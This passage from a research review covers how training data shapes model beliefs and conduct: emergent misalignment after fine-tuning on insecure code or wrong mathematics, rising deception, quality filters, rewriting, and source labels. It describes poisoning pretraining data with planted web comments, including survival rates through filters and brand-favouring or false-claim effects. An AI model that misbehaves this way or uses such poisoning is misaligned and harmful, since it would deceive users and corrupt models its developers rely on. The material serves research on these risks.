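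Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not show that training on real news makes a model misbehave. They did not test events after the training cutoff, and their true controls contained only facts that the model already believed. A dated update may also be easier to accept than a flat contradiction, since Britain can have been in the EU in 2015 and out of it in 2021. The risk that true updates worsen a model's conduct is an extrapolation until someone trains a model on surprising but true events and then asks it the usual questions, which would be a fairly cheap experiment.

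If the risk is real, there is no trade-off between conduct and belief when an update is true. The developer wants the model to believe the update, so explaining how the change came about and what followed from it should serve both aims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues recommend checking whether a model believes an update as well as whether it can repeat it.

Changing one fact can also damage a model's knowledge of others. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced true facts with false ones, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, in four Qwen and Gemma models, including Qwen3.6-27B. They then retested facts the models had previously answered correctly and that shared names linked to the changed fact, up to five links away. Pooled across the models, about 36 per cent of these answers became wrong. Facts were more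 vulnerable when their answers were well-connected names than when they were obscure ones. Because every replacement was false, the experiment does not show whether a true one would spread fewer errors.

### How far the results extend

The correlation is based on only twelve facts, so a couple of unusual ones could change it a lot. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned only Qwen and Gemma models, always with a method that trains a small set of added weights. They did not test models that reason before answering.

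Susceptibility varies widely between models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment and confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The effect tended to appear late in training, and in five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill being taught.

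Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight models on 13 sets of bad training data and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it changed. Ministral-3-14B changed a great deal and Qwen3.8-27B hardly at all, perhaps because its design put much of the network out of the fine-tuning method's reach. They also trained the models on wrong mathematics, after which the misalignment rate on the usual eight questions averaged 0.00, far below the 60 per cent that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found with Qwen3.6-27B. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues used training steps a fifth of the size and their errors may have been milder. But deception clearly rose in the same models, by nearly a third of the distance between its starting level and the maximum. A model can therefore score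 low on the usual questions even though its honesty has changed.

All these rates depend on another model's judgment of what counts as misaligned, and they change with the choice of judge, questions and cut-off score. Those choices could explain a difference of a few points between two facts, but the increase from 4 to over 60 per cent is too large for them to explain.

Later studies also make the quick recovery look less complete. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a misaligned Qwen model recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice and then resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

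Dubiński and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good examples, and its misbehaviour on ordinary questions nearly vanished. When a prompt asked for the answer as computer code, like the original training data, the model misbehaved ten times as often, though still in only 0.41 per cent of answers. The gap was larger when they diluted the bad data. With 20 per cent insecure code in the training set, GPT-4o misbehaved in under 0.4 per cent of answers to ordinary prompts and in 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for code. Wang and colleagues first saw an effect from insecure code when it made up three-quarters of the training data, but their tests did not include prompts of this kind.

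## Filtering, rewriting and marking the source of training text

Nobody can fact-check pretraining text by hand, so developers use programs to delete the worst of it, rewrite some of the rest and sometimes label its source. They mostly judge these programs by benchmark scores, and the best-known filters do not check whether a statement is true.

### What quality filters score

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the making of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of filtered web pages. Its developers had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages for educational value, using a prompt that adds up to five points:

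| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
| 2 | Elements relevant to education, even if superficial or disorganised |
| 3 | Key concepts from school curricula, presented coherently |
| 4 | A clear and consistent style, as in a textbook chapter, perhaps with exercises |
| 5 | Detailed reasoning that is easy to follow and ideal for teaching at school |

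They then trained a small classifier to imitate these scores and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of their web text. They kept only pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

None of the five points depends on accuracy. Suppose a well-written school page wrongly gives 1899 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, explains why people built it, and ends with an exercise on how old it was in 1937. Under the prompt's wording, the page could earn four or five points. Llama might detect the wrong date and lower the score because a teacher would not want the page, but the prompt does not instruct it to. The small classifier is even less likely to detect the error, because it only learned to predict the score from a numerical summary of the text. A badly organised page with the right date would probably get two points, and the filter would delete it.

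The filter works by its developers' own standard. Models with 1.71 billion weights scored 37 per cent on the MMLU knowledge test after training on FineWeb-Edu, compared with 33 per cent after training on the same amount of unfiltered FineWeb. On school science questions they scored 57 per cent, up from 46. So a filter can improve factual answers even if its prompt doesn't mention truth, perhaps because textbook-like pages contain more facts, and state them more clearly, than the average web page. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still uses the prompt, changed only to name the language of the page.

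Another influential filter, from *DataComp-LM* (2024), has no written criteria at all. Its developers trained a simple classifier to separate about 200,000 examples of "good" text from as many random web pages, then kept the tenth of the web that looked most like the good examples. They tried several kinds of good text and trained a model with seven billion weights on each selection. The average score covers 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers:

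| Examples of good text | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Chat instructions and popular Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, other web pages and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The instructions came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of model-written requests and answers, and the explanations came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Nobody had checked either source as carefully as Wikipedia's editors check articles. Reddit users may vote down answers they know are wrong, but they also vote for answers that are fun to read. The MMLU scores are close to the 25 per cent that guessing would give, so the average score is more informative.

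This result is evidence against equating good training text with encyclopedias, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy than it seems, because a page that resembles Wikipedia is not necessarily as accurate as Wikipedia. The developers also replaced a third of the filtered web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange, and the average score of a smaller model fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The same addition to a less carefully filtered set raised the score by 2.2 points. They also tried ranking pages by how prominently other pages linked to them, a rough measure of reputation. Keeping the top fifth gave a score of 26.1, slightly worse than the 27.5 without quality filtering.

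The classifier strongly favors one format. Most of the examples of good text it was trained on are instructions or answers to questions, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) looked at surprising scores from a classifier trained in the same way and suggests that it had learned to treat news articles as low quality because they are not written as questions and answers. If so, filtering could remove an accurate news report and keep a chatty, mistaken answer.

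### The same page in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects the scores that classifiers give web pages. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a Qwen model rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 per cent of the pages went from rejected to accepted at the usual cut-off of 3. For two similar classifiers from Nvidia, the figures were 5 and 7 per cent.

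Rewriting raised the scores in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined. Part of the increase may be deserved, because a tidier page is easier to learn from, though this automatic rewriting also introduces mistakes. The scores also seem inflated before any rewriting. When students rated 100 pages by the same five-point scheme, they gave 0.77 points less on average than a Llama model did. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot with style, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

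Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's result suggests that a Wikipedia style would raise a false article's score as much as a true one's, since the classifier responds to style and does not score truth separately. They did not test false articles.

A developer could add a score for factual accuracy, but it would be hard to calculate. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) gives a judging model a Wikipedia passage and two answers, and instructs it to choose the more factually faithful answer while ignoring fluency and style. This works when someone has already found the right passage. Most web pages don't come with one, and searching for evidence on every claim in 15 trillion tokens would take far more computation than running a small classifier once. The judging model would also have to rely on its own knowledge for anything Wikipedia leaves out, which would bring back the problem of true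 statements to which a model assigns a low probability.

### How much planted text gets through

People who want to influence a model can add text to pages they don't own, for example in public comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated this on saved copies of pages to estimate how much of the added text would reach a training set.

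Their estimate multiplies three shares. Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets. When the researchers put their own text in place of the comments, it survived the conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9 per cent of cases. The filters for Dolma 3, the training set of the Olmo 3 models, then kept 5.5 per cent of those pages:

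0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

So if someone tried this on every page, the planted text would reach the training set from about 13 pages in 10,000. Graf and colleagues note that this is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, about 7 documents in 10,000, although the first figure counts crawled pages and the second counts documents in the finished set. The estimate comes from one set of filters and is probably too high for sites with defences against automated comments.

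The filters removed most of the pages, but apparently not because of the planted text. With the original comments left in place, 7.2 per cent of the pages passed, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference between the two pass rates significant. One simulated page passed every filter with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The quality classifier scores a whole document, so a silly comment can pass when the article is sensible.

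They also trained models from scratch with small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When this text made up 0.001 per cent of the tokens, the favoured company came out ahead in 63.7 per cent of comparisons for a model with 1.3 billion weights, up from 52.5 per cent. Alber and colleagues found more harmful medical answers at the same share of tokens. However, ordinary fine-tuning on chat and safety examples removed most of the effect, leaving the model only 2.3 points above one trained without the planted text. Fine-tuning removed less of the effect in the smallest models. The planted text expressed opinions about brands, and I would not assume that fine-tuning suppresses a false date as easily.

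### What deleting text can cost

Filters also take out patterns that a model could have learned. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted scientific papers better than one trained on unfiltered FineWeb, with a perplexity of 23.4 compared with 32.3. But it did worse on Reddit posts (29.9 compared with 23.8) and on tweets in African American English (575 compared with 247). A developer who wants a model to understand how people talk would have to put some of the removed text back.

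*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that filtering out toxic text can make a model's toxicity harder to remove later. The researchers trained Olmo models with one billion weights on different proportions of clean and toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it, but their toxicity was also easier to find as a distinct direction in their activations, and therefore easier to remove. When the researchers adjusted the activations during text generation, models trained on some toxic text achieved a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than models trained only on clean text.

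The toxicity result may not apply to false text, because it depends on a correction after training and an insult is probably easier to recognise than a wrong date. Reading some misinformation might still help a model recognise it. Newer models' good scores on questions about popular misconceptions fit that idea, since text that debunks a myth usually has to repeat it, but nobody has shown that unmarked false statements help in this way. Guha and colleagues found no clear benefit from filtering worked solutions by answer.

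### How invented facts get into rewrites

Rewriting lets a developer keep more text than filtering does. A model paraphrases a web page or an encyclopedia article, and the developer adds the new version to the training set alongside the original or in its place. This improves badly written text and gives the model being trained several wordings of the same fact.

The rewriting model can add or drop details, though. Suppose the source reads "The tower opened in 1889, and some Parisians disliked it", and the rewrite reads "When the tower opened in May 1889, Parisians hated it." The rewrite has added the month and dropped "some". The month happens to be right, because the model learned it in training or got it by chance. For a less famous building, it would more likely be wrong, and nothing in the sentence would show which words came from the source.

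*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes an audit of 501 medical texts that a model had rewritten. A second model flagged rewrites that contained invented facts, added or dropped a "not", or changed a clinical relation. The researchers read every pair flagged for invented facts and confirmed that most of the flags were correct. When a source had little content, the rewriting model sometimes made up a fluent story about a patient. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and in one case reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline.

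That reversed guideline is a worse error than a typo on a web page. The rewrite is well written and looks like medical text, and a quality filter would probably score it above the original. If the developer made several rewrites from it, they would also be consistent with each other.

Small models often fail to stay faithful to the source when they rewrite text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), an OLMo 2 model with one billion weights converted 1,000 web documents into other formats, and only 34.8 per cent of its versions counted as faithful. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the quality of the text raised this to 55.0 per cent, and adding a reward for faithfulness raised it to 96.1 per cent. That still leaves about one version in 25 unfaithful, which amounts to many documents at the scale of pretraining.

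*RePro* (2025) uses similar rewards. Its rewriting model must keep the meaning close to the original, as measured by an automatic similarity score, preserve the structure of headings and lists, and stay within a length limit that discourages adding material. I expect a similarity score to detect an invented story much more reliably than a wrong digit, because changing 1889 to 1899 alters only one token in a paragraph.

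### Repetition and rephrasing in Kimi K2

*Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, contains the clearest test of rephrasing from a large commercial project. The model was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Good factual text was scarce, and the team found that one pass over it was not enough for a model to learn it, while many passes brought diminishing gains.

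They therefore had a model rephrase such text in varied styles and from different perspectives. They split long documents into chunks and rewrote them in order, giving the model the earlier chunks as context to keep the result coherent. Then they compared each rewritten passage with its source to check that the meaning matched. The report describes this check as initial quality control and does not give the share of passages that failed.

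To see whether rephrasing helped, the team continued training from an early version of Kimi K2 in three ways and tested it on the hard factual questions in SimpleQA:

| Training text | Passes through it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.94% |

The model saw each article about ten times in every case. Most of the gain came from switching to a single rephrased version. Variety alone doesn't easily explain this, because that version was repeated just as often as the original. Perhaps the rephrased text stated facts more directly. Using ten different versions added another 1.55 points, which is more like the benefit of variety that Behnia and colleagues found in their artificial language.

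The comparison did not include rephrasing without the fidelity check, so it cannot show how much the check contributed. The team rephrased each large collection at most twice in the final training set. They list factual accuracy and hallucination among the unsolved problems in extending the method to other kinds of sources. They rewrote mathematics documents as study notes, where a mistake in a step might matter more than a mistake in a name.

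Other work also suggests that rewriting can help overall, despite the invented details. *Recycling the Web* (2025) added rewritten pages to filtered web text and trained models with three and seven billion weights. The larger model's score on a group of knowledge tests rose from 0.513 to 0.543, and its score on one version of TruthfulQA rose from 0.361 to 0.406. The smaller model also improved. However, these tests cover common subjects, where a rewriting model is likely to get its additions right, and they would not detect an invented detail about an obscure person.

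By 2026, developers commonly included rewritten text in training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's despite the similar name, lists rewrites in two of its five collections of training data. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on Moonshot's next model, attributes a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency to better "training and data recipes" and several changes to the model's design.

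*It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest in tying model-written text to a source. Every fact its training set is meant to teach comes from a real Wikipedia passage. Its reasoning traces also include expressions of uncertainty, so that a model might learn to give the right century instead of the wrong year. The paper criticises earlier methods that expand a source without checking the result, because whatever the writing model makes up then passes to the model trained on its text.

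These checks all compare a rewrite with its source, not with the facts. If the source wrongly gives 1899 for the Eiffel Tower, a faithful rewrite does too. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages containing their planted text into good encyclopedic English. Random characters survived in about 1 per cent of documents, but slanted claims about companies survived in 65 per cent. Rewriting therefore cleans up text that a reader would have distrusted anyway, and makes the remaining false claims read better.

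### Junk text and the name of a source

Labeling the source of training text can help a model even without filtering or rewriting. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how many facts small transformers could store, using biographies of invented people. They then added junk biographies, so that only one training token in eight was about the people they would later test the model on. The other seven were about a huge number of other people, most of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them.

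When each useful biography appeared 100 times, the models stored about a twentieth of what they had stored without the junk. At 300 appearances, they still stored only about a third. But junk made up of a small set of biographies repeated many times did almost no harm, because the model could learn those quickly and continue learning the useful ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of twenty to a factor of about two by putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography. A developer could similarly put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia article. Nobody told the model that the token marked facts worth remembering. It presumably learned that facts after the token came up again and facts without it almost never did, so storing the marked facts lowered its training loss later.

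The junk biographies in this experiment were as accurate as the useful ones, in the sense that both were invented and neither contradicted anything. So the result concerns the harm from facts that never recur, and true statements that each appear only once could do the same harm. The experiment also gives the source view some of its best support, since a name at the top of a page changed what the model stored.

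In 2025, Tianyu Gao and colleagues tested the idea on real web text by putting each page's web address in front of it. They left the address out of the loss, so the model could use it as a clue without having to predict it. They removed the addresses for the last tenth of training, because otherwise the model would do worse on prompts without one. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched an ordinarily trained model on standard tests with a third less data.

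The method adds little direct overhead. The addresses take up a few tokens per page, and the developer has to keep them attached through every stage of cleaning, then leave them out of the last stretch of training. The method cannot help with text that has lost its address, such as a scanned book with a wrong date in the library's records.

After training, putting a web address at the start of a prompt also changed what the model wrote. "wikipedia.org" made its text less toxic, and "factquizmaster.com" improved its answers to general knowledge questions. The second address was invented and no such site appeared in the training text, so the model was responding to how the name sounded. A respectable-sounding address doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone who publishes falsehoods can register one for a few dollars.

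### Learning which sources to trust

Models can also learn that a source is reliable from whether it agrees with other text. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving famous people, such as Cleopatra, meaningless code names. Some training sentences defined a code name, and other training text contained questions and answers about the person behind it. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with one tag matched the answers, while those with the other did not.

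The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new code names, with no questions about them. It later answered questions better about the names whose definitions carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the tag's wording suggested reliability, so the model must have learned from the earlier training text that the tag was reliable. This is roughly the ability that the source view assumes models have, though in real text the signs of a source are much messier than a fixed tag at the start of a sentence.

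Joshi and colleagues, whose work on "personas" Krestnikov cites, studied groups of writers instead of single sources. They propose that people who are right about one thing tend to be right about others and to write in recognisable ways, so a model can learn something like a truthful persona. As evidence, they found that a probe of a model's activations could often predict whether its answer would be truthful before it began writing. Fine-tuning on true answers about some subjects also made the model more truthful about others. In a small artificial arithmetic setting, the model carried truthfulness over to new questions only if the same writers were consistently truthful across many questions.

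This could explain why a little fine-tuning on careful answers has a large effect. The model would only be learning which writers in its pretraining text to imitate, not new facts. It also implies that writing false training text in a sober, expert style is risky, because such text would blur the difference between the two groups. I find the account plausible, but a probe could also be detecting how familiar the question is, and models answer familiar questions more truthfully for other reasons.

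Slocum and colleagues, however, found that models learned false claims about as well whether or not the documents seemed to come from reputable people and institutions. In the work on code names, the tag predicted which definitions would help with the rest of the training text. In the false documents, every source made the same false claims, so paying attention to the source would not have lowered the loss. If this difference explains the results, a source label should help mainly when the training set also contains better sources that disagree with the worse ones.

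Labels also depend on what happened to the text before training. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat readers' comments separately from the article above them, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Merging an article and its comments into one plain document removes the boundary between them. Rewriting can do more damage, because a forum post rewritten in the style of Wikipedia loses the spelling mistakes, slang and "I think" that would have shown what kind of text it was. A developer who rewrites text could keep the original web address at the top and instruct the rewriting model to preserve expressions of doubt. This would take almost no extra effort, and it would be worth comparing with the usual practice on the same set of pages, including some with known falsehoods.
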